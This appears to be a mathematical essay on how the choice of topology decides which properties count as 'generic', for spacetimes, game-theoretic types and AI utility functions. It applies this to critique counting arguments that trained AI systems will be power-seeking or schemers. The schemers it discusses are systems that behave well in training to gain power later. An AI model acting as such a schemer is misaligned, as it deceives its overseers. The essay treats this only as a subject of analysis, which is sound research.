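*Definitions and Contextualism for Topologies on the Space of Spacetimes* (Fletcher, 2015) states that metrics with closed timelike curves are generic in the compact-open topology when spacetime has at least three dimensions. Hawking uses the open topology for this question. In that topology, a metric is stably causal exactly when the universe has a *cosmic time function*, a quantity that increases along every path into the future.

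Under Hawking's test, neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is ever stable in the pointwise topology, because every neighbourhood contains goals of both kinds. In the uniform topology, having a clear winner is stable and lacking a best outcome never is. Hawking also uses a stricter definition of "generic", which requires a property to hold on an open dense set. By that definition, lacking a best outcome is not generic even in the pointwise topology, since the set of goals without one contains no non-empty open set. Having a best outcome is generic in the uniform topology by either definition.

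### Geroch's examples

The physicist Robert Geroch thought that the compact-open topology was too coarse and the open topology too fine. Fletcher (2020), in *Global Spacetime Similarity*, analyses Geroch's three examples. Two are sequences of metrics that alter one coefficient of flat spacetime, which has no gravity. In flat spacetime this coefficient is 1 everywhere.

In one sequence, the m-th metric changes the coefficient at position x to

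1 + m/(1 + (x − m)²).

This adds a bump of height m, centred at x = m. When m is 1,000, the coefficient changes by at most about 0.001 between x = −10 and x = 10, but by 1,000 at the centre of the bump. The change tends to zero on any bounded region as m grows, so the sequence converges to flat spacetime in the compact-open topology. Geroch objected that a universe with an ever larger bump is not approaching flatness, however far away the bump is.

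In the other sequence, the bump stays where it is and shrinks. At distance r from the origin, the m-th metric adds 1/(m² + r²) to the coefficient, which is at most 1/m². These metrics don't approach flat spacetime in the open topology, although intuitively they do. A neighbourhood of flat spacetime can require agreement to within 1/(1 + r²)² at distance r, and every bump exceeds that margin beyond a distance of √m.

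The remaining example multiplies a whole metric by a positive number λ. Metrics that differ only in this way can represent the same physical universe, yet in the open topology the metric does not vary continuously with λ.

The open topology has a counterpart for goals, the *box topology*. A neighbourhood of u contains every goal v with |u(n) − v(n)| < ε(n) at each outcome n, where the margins ε(n) can be any positive numbers. The box topology has the same defect as the open topology. If the margin at outcome n is 1/n, the neighbourhood of the goal that gives 1/2 to every outcome contains no other constant goal, so a gradual change from one constant goal to another is not continuous.

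In the box topology, neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is generic:

1. Let u(n) = 1 − 1/n, and let the margin at outcome n be 1/(4n(n + 1)). Consecutive values of u differ by 1/(n(n + 1)), so every goal in this neighbourhood increases at every step and has no best outcome.
2. Every goal within 0.1 of the one that gives 1 to outcome 1 and 0 to the rest has outcome 1 as its best.
3. The proof of the Baire category theorem still works if we replace the shrinking balls with nested closed intervals at each outcome, so no non-empty open set is meager.
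4. The goals with a best outcome and the goals without one each contain a non-empty open set. Neither set is meager, so neither is residual.

The uniform topology is finer than the pointwise topology, and the box topology is finer still. Most utility functions have no best outcome under the pointwise topology, most have one under the uniform topology, and neither claim holds under the box topology.

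### The argument against a canonical topology

Fletcher (2014), in *Similarity, Topology, and Physical Significance in Relativity Theory*, argues that every choice of topology for spacetimes faces a no-go result to some extent, and that the details of a problem should guide the choice. Against the two standard families, the argument runs as follows:

1. A canonical topology would settle every question about similarity, including which families of metrics vary continuously and which properties are stable.
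2. Gradually rescaling a metric is a continuous change. The open topology gives the wrong answer here.
3. Some metrics are stably causal. The compact-open topology gives the wrong answer here.
4. Neither topology is therefore canonical.

This rules out only two candidates, and a topology between them might satisfy both demands. Fletcher's *Global Spacetime Similarity* has an argument that also covers intermediate topologies:

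1. Adding the same field to two metrics does not change whether they are close. Any topology in which addition is continuous has this property, called *translation invariance*.
2. Geroch's shrinking bumps converge to flat spacetime.
3. The same bumps, added to a metric whose coefficient is eᵗ at time t, do not converge to that metric.
4. By premise 1, the two sequences either both converge or both fail to, which contradicts premises 2 and 3.

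Premise 3 depends on measuring a change relative to the metric it alters, so someone who measures changes in absolute terms would reject it. At t = −20, the coefficient eᵗ is about 0.000000002. The hundredth bump is still 0.0001 high at its centre, which is nearly 50,000 times as large, and the ratio grows without limit as t decreases.

Fletcher rejects premise 1 instead, and constructs a "global topology" in which the same change can be small for one metric and large for another. This topology gives the right answer in all three of Geroch's examples, and a spacetime is still stably causal exactly when it has a cosmic time function. More generally, Fletcher shows that virtually every theorem about which *conformally invariant* properties are stable or generic in the open topology has a counterpart in the global one. Conformally invariant properties stay the same when we multiply the metric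 by a positive factor, even one that varies from place to place. It is an open question whether theorems about other properties also have counterparts, such as theorems about whether the path of a freely falling object can end abruptly.

The no-go argument does not exclude topologies without translation invariance, so it is weaker than it first appears. But the global topology is not canonical. Fletcher designed it for questions about a whole universe, and a topology is too coarse or too fine only for a particular purpose. For a property of a bounded region, Hawking and Fletcher both recommend the compact-open topology.

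Translation invariance is also open to doubt for goals, because the same small change in utility can reverse one agent's choice and leave another's unchanged. The uniqueness theorem for the pointwise topology relied on continuous addition, which implies translation invariance.

### The electronic mail game

In game theory, a player's *type* is a complete description of what the player believes about the facts, about the other player's beliefs, about the other player's beliefs about the first player's beliefs, and so on without end. In the *product topology*, two types are close if their beliefs nearly agree up to some finite level. This is similar to the pointwise topology on goals, with levels of belief in place of outcomes.

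The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game shows that types can be close in this sense and still play differently. *Topologies on types* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2006) uses a version in which two players each decide whether to invest. A player who does not invest gets 0. A player who invests gets 1 if conditions are good and the other player also invests, and −2 otherwise.

Suppose conditions are bad with probability 0.1, and only player 1 learns whether they are. If they are good, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer, and each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer received.

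1. If conditions are bad, player 1 knows it and does not invest.
2. If player 2 receives nothing, either conditions are bad (probability 0.1) or they are good and the message got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that they are bad is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Investing is worth at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.58, so player 2 does not invest.
3. If player 1 sends a message and gets no confirmation, either the message got lost (0.09) or the confirmation did (0.081). The chance that player 2 received nothing, and so will not invest, is again about 0.53. Investing is again worth at most −0.58.
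4. The same calculation applies to every later message, so neither player invests, however many messages arrive.

If it were common knowledge that conditions are good, investing would be reasonable, since each player gets 1 if both invest. After a million confirmations, player 1's beliefs match common knowledge up to about two million levels, but player 1 would still lose at least 0.58 on average by investing.

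### Closeness defined by behaviour

Dekel and colleagues define a topology in which similar types behave similarly. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about which rationalizable action the other player will choose. It is ε-rationalizable if the same holds when players may settle for up to ε less than the best they could expect. For a given type, each action in each game has a smallest ε that makes it ε-rationalizable. In the *strategic topology*, types converge to a limit type if these smallest values of ε converge to the limit type's values in every game. In the electronic mail game, the smallest ε for investing is 0 under common knowledge and about 0.58 after any finite exchange in good conditions, so the types no longer converge.

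Replacing the product topology with the strategic one changes which types can approximate others. Players have a *common prior* if they all form their beliefs by updating the same probability distribution on private information. A type is *finite* if it belongs to a model with finitely many types. Barton Lipman proved that finite common-prior types are dense in the product topology. Oyama (2015), in *Properties of the Product Topology on the Universal Type Space*, illustrates this with two players who openly disagree, one giving a state probability 2/3 and the other 1/3. For any given level, some finite model with a common prior reproduces these beliefs up to that level.

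Finite common-prior types are not dense in the strategic topology. The proof by Dekel and colleagues uses a trade between two players. If both accept, the state determines which one gains 1 and which one loses 2. A player who accepts alone loses 2, and refusing is worth 0. Both players might accept if each is certain that the state favours them and that the other is certain of the opposite. Now suppose the players share a common prior and accept only if they expect to lose at most 1/4. Anyone who accepts must then see at least a 7/12 chance that the state favours them and the other player also accepts. Under the shared prior, the two favourable states would together need at least 14/12 of the probability that both accept, which is impossible.

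Changing the topology can also make a generic property non-generic. Muhamet Yildiz proved that, in each of a broad class of games, the types with only one rationalizable action form an open dense set in the product topology. In the strategic topology, some open sets contain only types with several rationalizable actions, so having just one is not generic.

Dekel and colleagues also prove that finite types are dense in the strategic topology, so a finite model can approximate any player's behaviour. But finite types are meager in both the product and strategic topologies. Similarly, goals with a best outcome are both dense and meager in the pointwise topology.

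Whether finite types are dense also depends on whether the required closeness can vary between games. In the strategic topology, how close two types must be to guarantee similar behaviour can depend on how many actions a game has. The *uniform strategic topology* requires the same degree of closeness to work in all games. Finite types are nowhere dense in this topology, according to *Uniform topologies on types* (Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2010). An economist who knows the game can therefore find a finite model that is good enough for it, but in general cannot find one that is good enough for every game.

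Dekel and colleagues consider uniformity too demanding, because games with very many actions usually have a structure that gives similar actions similar results. Chen and colleagues find the two versions equally compelling in advance. They point out that uniformity matters when the game isn't fixed beforehand, as in *mechanism design*, where economists choose the rules of a game to get a desired result.

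### Whether behaviour settles the matter for goals

A defender of a canonical topology could reply that goals matter only through the choices they lead to, so the right topology is the one in which close goals produce similar choices. The electronic mail game partly supports this reply, because it gives a reason not to use the product topology when predicting play. But an agent's choices depend on its options, and different assumptions about those options lead to different topologies.

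Pointwise closeness between goals is enough to make an agent's regret small on one menu at a time. Suppose a sequence of goals converges pointwise to u, and an agent will choose from a fixed, finite menu of lotteries. Some finite list of outcomes carries nearly all the probability of every lottery on the menu, so the expected utility of each lottery converges to its value under u. The agent's regret, measured by u, therefore tends to zero.

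If closeness must limit regret on all menus at once, we need the uniform topology. The product topology is not enough because, as an earlier example showed, two goals can agree on the first million outcomes and still produce the largest possible regret on a menu of two later ones.

The choice of topology also depends on whether the stakes are bounded. Dekel and colleagues assume a fixed bound on payoffs, and note that without one, any two types would play very differently in some game, so behaviour would be continuous only in the *discrete* topology, where every set is open. The same happens with goals if stakes can grow without limit. A regret of 0.001 becomes 1,000 if we multiply the stakes by a million, so two goals would be close only if they never led to different choices. If we use one rescaled utility function for each preference, every goal is isolated from the rest, so a property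 is generic only if every goal has it.

Each of these assumptions gives a topology based on behaviour, but they give different answers about whether most goals have a best outcome. The reply therefore replaces the choice of a topology with a choice of menus and stakes. This is still progress, because menus and stakes depend partly on facts about an agent's situation, such as the limits on its reach. But designers of an AI system may not know what options it will have later, like economists who do not know the game in advance.

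### Matching topologies to purposes

Fletcher uses the term *methodological contextualism* for the view that the choice of topology should depend on the question. Fletcher matches topologies to questions by scope. Questions about single points call for a topology that controls only finitely many points, and questions about a whole spacetime call for something like the open topology. We can do the same for goals by asking what a tester, a trainer and someone who wants a guarantee each need to know.

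A tester who runs finitely many trials can learn at most that a system's goal lies in a certain pointwise neighbourhood. The trials can establish that the system values outcome 7 more than outcome 3, because that property is open. They cannot establish whether the goal has a best outcome. Whatever the results, most (in the sense of Baire category) of the goals consistent with them have no best outcome, but this does not give a probability that the system under test has such a goal.

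Training often minimises an average squared error. Let w(n) be the share of outcome n in the training data. The corresponding distance, a weighted version of the L2 norm, is

D(u, v) = √(Σ w(n)(u(n) − v(n))²).

Hawking mentions a similar option for spacetimes, the *Sobolev topologies*, which require the integrals of squared differences to be small. Two goals can be close in this sense even if they differ greatly at a rare outcome. If an outcome makes up one millionth of the data, changing its value from 0 to 1 moves a goal by only 0.001. But a powerful optimiser might be able to bring about that outcome for certain.

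If every outcome has a positive share, D gives the pointwise topology, like the summed weights considered earlier, and most goals have no best outcome. But suppose one outcome, z, never occurs in the data, while all the others have positive shares. Neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is then generic:

1. Goals that differ only at z are at distance 0, so a closed set that contains one of them contains them all.
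2. If the goals with a best outcome were meager, countably many closed, nowhere dense sets would cover them.
3. Any goal has a best outcome once we raise its value at z to 1. By step 1, the closed sets would therefore cover the whole space. The Baire category theorem rules this out, since the space is complete once we merge goals at distance 0.
4. For most goals, the values at the other outcomes come arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. Such a goal has no best outcome once we lower its value at z to 0. By the same reasoning, the goals without a best outcome are not meager either.

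A finite data set gives infinitely many outcomes a share of zero, and a similar argument gives the same result. A tester differs from a trainer with finite data because the pointwise topology allows for every finite list of outcomes, whereas a data set is a single list.

A guarantee against an optimiser that can bring about any outcome needs uniform closeness, but weaker closeness can be enough for an agent that can bring about only some outcomes. The table compares these proposals with those from the earlier subsections.

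| Purpose or proposal | When goals are close | Topology | Which is generic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, with any finite list of trials | They nearly agree on the list | Pointwise | No best outcome |
| Training, with a positive share for every outcome | Their average squared difference is small | Pointwise | No best outcome |
| Training on a finite data set | They nearly agree on the data | Coarser than pointwise | Neither |
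| Guarantee against a powerful optimiser | They nearly agree at every outcome | Uniform | A best outcome |
| Counterpart of the open topology for spacetimes | They agree within margins that can shrink at any rate | Box | Neither |
| Similar behaviour at unlimited stakes | They always lead to the same choices | Discrete | Neither |

Matching topologies to purposes helps expose safety arguments that use "close" in two different senses. Such an argument might say that tests show an AI's goal to be close to the intended one, that an agent with a goal close to the intended one does little harm, and therefore that the AI will do little harm. The tests support only pointwise closeness, but if the AI is powerful, the premise about harm requires uniform closeness. Both premises can be true, each in its own sense, while the conclusion is false.

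An argument that AI is dangerous can contain the same mistake. In the pointwise topology, most goals have no best outcome, but it doesn't follow that a slight error in training would produce such a goal. If the intended goal has one outcome that is better than every other by a fixed margin, and the error is small enough at every outcome, the resulting goal has the same best outcome.

### Objections to choosing by purpose

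One worry about contextualism is that it lets people choose a topology for the verdict it gives. Almost any set of goals is generic in some Polish topology, so this freedom could be considerable. A canonical topology would remove it, while contextualism limits it only if people state their question first and can explain why their notion of closeness fits that question. This requirement excludes topologies that arbitrarily match goals with points on the real line, since no question about testing, training or regret leads to them. It still allows both the pointwise and uniform topologies.

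The claim that most goals are dangerous raises a further difficulty, because its purpose is unclear. Uniform closeness is appropriate for asking whether an error in a goal could be very harmful, but not necessarily for asking how common dangerous goals are. Pointwise closeness describes which goals a finite set of tests leaves open, but these may not be the goals that training tends to produce. To draw a conclusion about real systems from the result under either topology, we would need a reason to think that the process that gives a system its goal avoids sets that are meager in that topology. Neither the limits of testing nor the need for a guarantee gives us such a reason.

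## The goals a trained system can represent

A theorem about most goals might seem to predict what a trained AI system will want. The argument would run as follows:

1. *Genericity premise.* Some property, such as having no best outcome, is generic among goals.
2. *Typicality premise.* The goal of a trained system is a typical goal.
3. *Conclusion.* The system therefore probably has the property.

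Whether the genericity premise is true depends on the topology. The typicality premise fails in the pointwise, uniform, weighted and box topologies, because the set of all goals a real system could have is meager in each one.

The published theorems about most goals use counting or probability instead of Baire category, but predictions based on them need a similar premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* ends by saying that it has not argued that the final goals of real AI agents will be "anything close to randomly generated". Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers whether training will produce schemers, systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A "strict counting argument" that it will assumes that training in effect picks a model uniformly at random from all those that perform well, and that most of these are schemers. Carlsmith gives more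 weight to a weaker version that does not base a prediction directly on the count.

In these four topologies, a set containing a single goal is meager, so every goal belongs to some meager set and "typical" cannot mean outside all of them. The typicality premise has to mean something weaker, for example that we can ignore meager sets when predicting the result of training, as we usually ignore events of probability zero.

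### Goals that a program can compute

A goal is *computable* if some program, given the number of an outcome and a margin of error, calculates that outcome's utility to within the margin. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many programs and therefore only countably many computable goals. Each single goal is nowhere dense, because an arbitrarily small change to one value gives a different goal, so the countable set of computable goals is meager.

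Uncomputability is thus a generic property, so the argument above implies that a trained system probably has a goal that no program can compute. But the system is itself a program, and if it chooses by computing utilities, its goal is computable. The conclusion is then false even though the genericity premise is true, so the typicality premise must be false.

This problem arises even if a system does not store a utility function. Suppose we infer its goal from its behaviour, using any fixed rule that assigns at most one goal to each program. There are only countably many programs, so the rule can yield only countably many goals. The set of these goals is still meager, even if some are uncomputable.

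In a more practical example, a system with limited precision stores each utility in 16 bits, so it can use at most 65,536 different values. One of the values it uses is the highest, so its goal has a best outcome. If there are infinitely many outcomes, some of them must also share a value, so every such system has ties, even though having no ties is generic in both the pointwise and uniform topologies.

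The argument still fails if we restrict it to computable goals. These goals form a countable space in which no goal is isolated, so the space is meager in itself, like the rationals. Any property of computable goals and its negation are therefore both generic.

### Goals with finitely many adjustable numbers

Mathematicians usually treat the adjustable numbers in a neural network, its *parameters*, as real numbers. There are then uncountably many settings, so counting no longer shows that the network's goals are meager, though a different proof does.

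A system with one parameter t between 0 and 1 might assign utility t to outcome 1 and t² to outcome 2. The pairs of utilities it can represent form a curve in the unit square. If u(1) is 0.5, then u(2) has to be 0.25, so the system cannot represent a goal with utilities 0.5 and 0.26.

The curve has no area. If the range of t is divided into 1,000 equal steps, u(1) changes by 0.001 during each step and u(2) by at most 0.002, so a square of side 0.002 covers that piece of the curve. The thousand squares have a total area of 0.004, and with a million steps the total falls to 0.000004. The curve is also closed, and a closed set with no area contains no open set, so the curve is nowhere dense in the square of possible values for u(1) and u(2). The goals whose first two values lie on the curve are therefore nowhere dense too, whatever values the system assigns to later outcomes.

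A curve can have no area and still be dense in the square, meaning that it passes within any given distance of every point. If t can be any real number, the curve with u(1) = sin²(t) and u(2) = sin²(√2·t) never settles into a cycle and is dense. It is also meager, because the same covering argument works for each finite stretch of it.

The general proof compares p parameters with p + 1 outcomes. It assumes that the utility of each outcome is *locally Lipschitz* in the parameters. That is, over any bounded range of parameters, the utility changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the parameters. The multiple can differ between outcomes.

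1. Choose any p + 1 outcomes. Each setting of the parameters gives a point in a cube with p + 1 dimensions.
2. Consider the settings with every parameter between −R and R. Divide them into kᵖ small cubes. Within one small cube, each of the p + 1 utilities varies by at most C/k, for some constant C.
3. The resulting points therefore fit into kᵖ cubes of side C/k, whose total volume is Cᵖ⁺¹/k. Since k can be as large as we like, the points have volume zero.
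4. These points form a compact set, because they come from a closed, bounded range of parameters by a continuous rule. A compact set of volume zero is closed and contains no open set, so it is nowhere dense.
5. Restricting a goal to the chosen outcomes is a continuous operation, so the goals whose restrictions lie in this set are closed. The operation also turns open sets of goals into open sets of points, so these goals contain no non-empty open set.
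6. Let R be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The network's goals lie in a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

Step 5 holds in the pointwise, uniform, weighted and box topologies. In each, close goals have close values at any given outcome, and we can change p + 1 values slightly without leaving an open set. Step 5 can fail in the topology that comes from a finite data set, if the data contain p or fewer outcomes, but neither having a best outcome nor lacking one is generic there anyway.

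There are countably many ways to build a network from a given list of components, so the goals of networks of all sizes together still form a meager set.

The proof needs more than continuity. A space-filling curve is continuous and passes through every point of a square, and in the pointwise topology some continuous curve even passes through every goal. Real networks do not behave like this. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove that a network's output is locally Lipschitz in its parameters if its *activation function*, the simple nonlinear rule that each artificial neuron applies, is also locally Lipschitz. All activation functions in common use meet this condition.

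### What fixed-size networks can realise

When an outcome is an amount between 0 and 1 and goals are continuous functions of it, a shorter proof uses only continuity. Petersen and colleagues show that if no parameter exceeds a fixed bound, the functions a network can produce form a compact set in the uniform topology. No compact set contains a ball in this space, because every ball contains infinitely many functions that stay a fixed distance apart, such as functions with narrow spikes in different places. Taking the bound to be 1, 2, 3, and so on again gives a countable union of nowhere dense sets. This proof does not work for numbered outcomes in the pointwise topology, where the space of all goals is itself compact.

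With standard activation functions, the set of functions that a fixed network can produce is also never convex, so the network may be unable to represent a mixture of two goals that it can represent individually. For many of these activation functions, including the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, Petersen and colleagues also prove that the set is not dense. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes such sets as having "arbitrarily large holes".

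Petersen and colleagues conjectured that the set of functions a ReLU network of fixed size can represent is at least closed in the uniform topology, and proved it for networks with one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output). The conjecture is false for deeper networks. Lindsey (2026), in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*, gives a counterexample with hidden layers of three and two neurons, which the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found in a search that Lindsey directed. The network subtracts one neuron's output from another's, and both neurons receive a shared term multiplied by a number M. As M grows, the shared term cancels wherever it is positive, and the network's output approaches a function that the same network cannot represent with any weights. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, give another counterexample,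 with layers of four and six neurons, in which a larger ReLU network can represent the limit.

Training towards such a limit would make the parameters grow without bound, since any bounded range of parameters gives a closed set. Even with these limits included, the functions of a fixed ReLU network are nowhere dense. A ReLU network with k hidden neurons divides its inputs into at most 2ᵏ convex pieces and is linear, up to a constant, on each. Lindsey proves that a limit of such functions also needs at most 2ᵏ pieces. But every ball of continuous functions contains curved ones that no finite number of linear pieces can match, so the network's functions and their limits together cannot fill any ball.

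### Approximating generic goals

A defender of the prediction could reply that a system only needs to approximate a generic goal. Some sets of representable goals are dense, so they contain approximations to every goal.

The set of functions a network can represent can be dense even when the network's size is fixed. In *Deep Network Approximation*, Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) design an activation function that lets one network approximate every continuous function on an interval to any accuracy. The network has 11 layers of 108 neurons, and only 32,622 of its parameters need adjusting. The set of functions it can represent is still meager, by the compactness proof.

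For numbered outcomes, one parameter t is enough to approximate any goal, even in the uniform topology. We can round every utility to the nearest multiple of 0.1, which leaves eleven possible values, and record the infinite list of values as the digits of t. Using only the even digits in base 21 leaves gaps between the codes for different lists. We can join the values across these gaps with straight lines, which makes each u(n) locally Lipschitz in t. Other ranges of t can hold finer roundings, so for any goal, some value of t comes as close as we like at every outcome. However, the utilities are extremely sensitive to t, and the utility of outcome 10 can change more than a trillion times as fast as t. Shen and colleagues warn of a similar "curse of memory", since their network's parameters may need enormous precision.

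But an approximation to a generic goal can lack the generic property. Suppose a ReLU network of any size receives the number n and outputs the utility of outcome n, cut off at 0 and 1. Its output consists of finitely many straight pieces, and the last piece either is constant or reaches 0 or 1, so from some outcome onward the utility never changes. The network therefore outputs only finitely many values, and its goal has a best outcome. Such goals are dense in the pointwise topology, because a large enough network can match any finite list of values by joining them with straight lines. They can therefore approximate a generic goal in that topology, even though a generic goal has no best outcome.

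Approximation preserves some properties. In the uniform topology, for example, a goal that ranks one outcome clearly above all others still ranks it first after any small enough change. So if the representable goals are dense in that topology, some of them must have such a top outcome, but this does not establish whether training tends to find those goals.

### Genericity over parameters

Another reply makes the claim about parameters instead of goals. A network's parameter space is finite-dimensional, so all norms on it make the same properties generic, and the dispute over topologies disappears. Some defenders of the counting argument for schemers make a similar move. They answer the criticism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by saying that the argument should count parameter settings instead of the functions they produce.

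A property that is generic among goals can fail to be generic among parameters, so a result about parameters needs its own proof. For example, suppose a network with one ReLU neuron and parameters a and b takes 1/n as input and gives outcome n the utility a/n + b, cut off at 0 and 1. If b and a + b are both negative, every outcome gets utility 0, so the agent is completely indifferent. Completely indifferent goals are nowhere dense in the space of goals, but the pairs (a, b) that produce this one form an open set in the parameter plane, and a uniform draw of a and b between −1 and 1 lands in that set with probability 3/8.

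Whether a best outcome exists also depends on the network's input. With 1/n as the input, if a is negative and b lies between 0 and 1, the utilities rise towards b without reaching it, so there is no best outcome. This happens in a quarter of the draws. If the network receives n instead, there is always a best outcome.

| Space | Goals with no best outcome |
|---|---|
| All goals, pointwise topology | Generic |
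| All goals, uniform topology | Nowhere dense |
| Parameters of the one-neuron network, input 1/n | Neither meager nor generic |
| Parameters of the one-neuron network, input n | None exist |

Whether a claim holds for most parameter settings therefore depends on the network's design and on how it represents outcomes. This is better than choosing a topology arbitrarily, because engineers know these facts about a given system.

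Closeness also differs between parameter space and function space. Nearby parameters give nearby functions, but Petersen and colleagues show that nearby functions can require very distant parameters. For example, a spike 0.001 high that rises over a width of one millionth is within 0.001 of the zero function, but its slope is 1,000, so a small network needs large parameters to produce it.

### From generic parameters to trained systems

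One result over parameters that does extend to training concerns whether language models lose information about their input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in transformers, the usual design for such models, different prompts almost always lead to different internal states at the last position in the text.

For any two prompts, the squared distance between the states they produce is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that power series describe it locally. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct a parameter setting at which the two states differ, so the settings at which the prompts collide, producing the same state, have volume zero. A finite vocabulary and a length limit allow only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the settings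 at which at least one pair collides also have volume zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) adds the topological version, in which the settings without collisions form an open dense set unless some pair collides at every setting.

To extend the result to trained models, Nikolaou and colleagues assume that the initial parameters come from a distribution with a density, which gives probability zero to every set of volume zero. They then prove that a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero. The parameters therefore still have a density after any fixed number of steps, so a collision has probability zero.

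This step relies on volume, and genericity could not replace it, because a meager set can have full volume. The initial parameters would then lie in that set with probability one.

The proof also makes assumptions about training, and von Strauss notes that clipping parameters or training at low precision falls outside them. In tests on existing models, rounding internal values to 4 bits produced some collisions, but rounding to 8 bits produced none. Engineers can also deliberately put a network in an exceptional set, as when they prune it by setting many of its parameters to exactly zero. For each parameter, the settings that make it zero are nowhere dense and have volume zero, but every pruned network has such a setting.

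When a property holds on one open region of parameters and fails on another, measuring how common it is requires probabilities. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates how much of the parameter space behaves like a given trained network, which requires first choosing a uniform or Gaussian measure. A uniform distribution over parameters usually gives an uneven distribution over functions, as in the example of complete indifference. *Deep lifts* (2026) cites early evidence of this in neural networks.

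Training can change these probabilities completely. Before training, the one-neuron network with input 1/n has no best outcome in a quarter of uniform draws. If training fits it exactly to u(1) = 0.2 and u(2) = 0.4, the only solution is a = −0.4 and b = 0.6, which has no best outcome. If the data are instead u(1) = 0.4 and u(2) = 0.2, the solution is a = 0.4 and b = 0, and outcome 1 is best. With input n, the data 0.2 and 0.4 give a utility of 0.2n up to the cut-off, so all outcomes from the fifth onward are tied for best.
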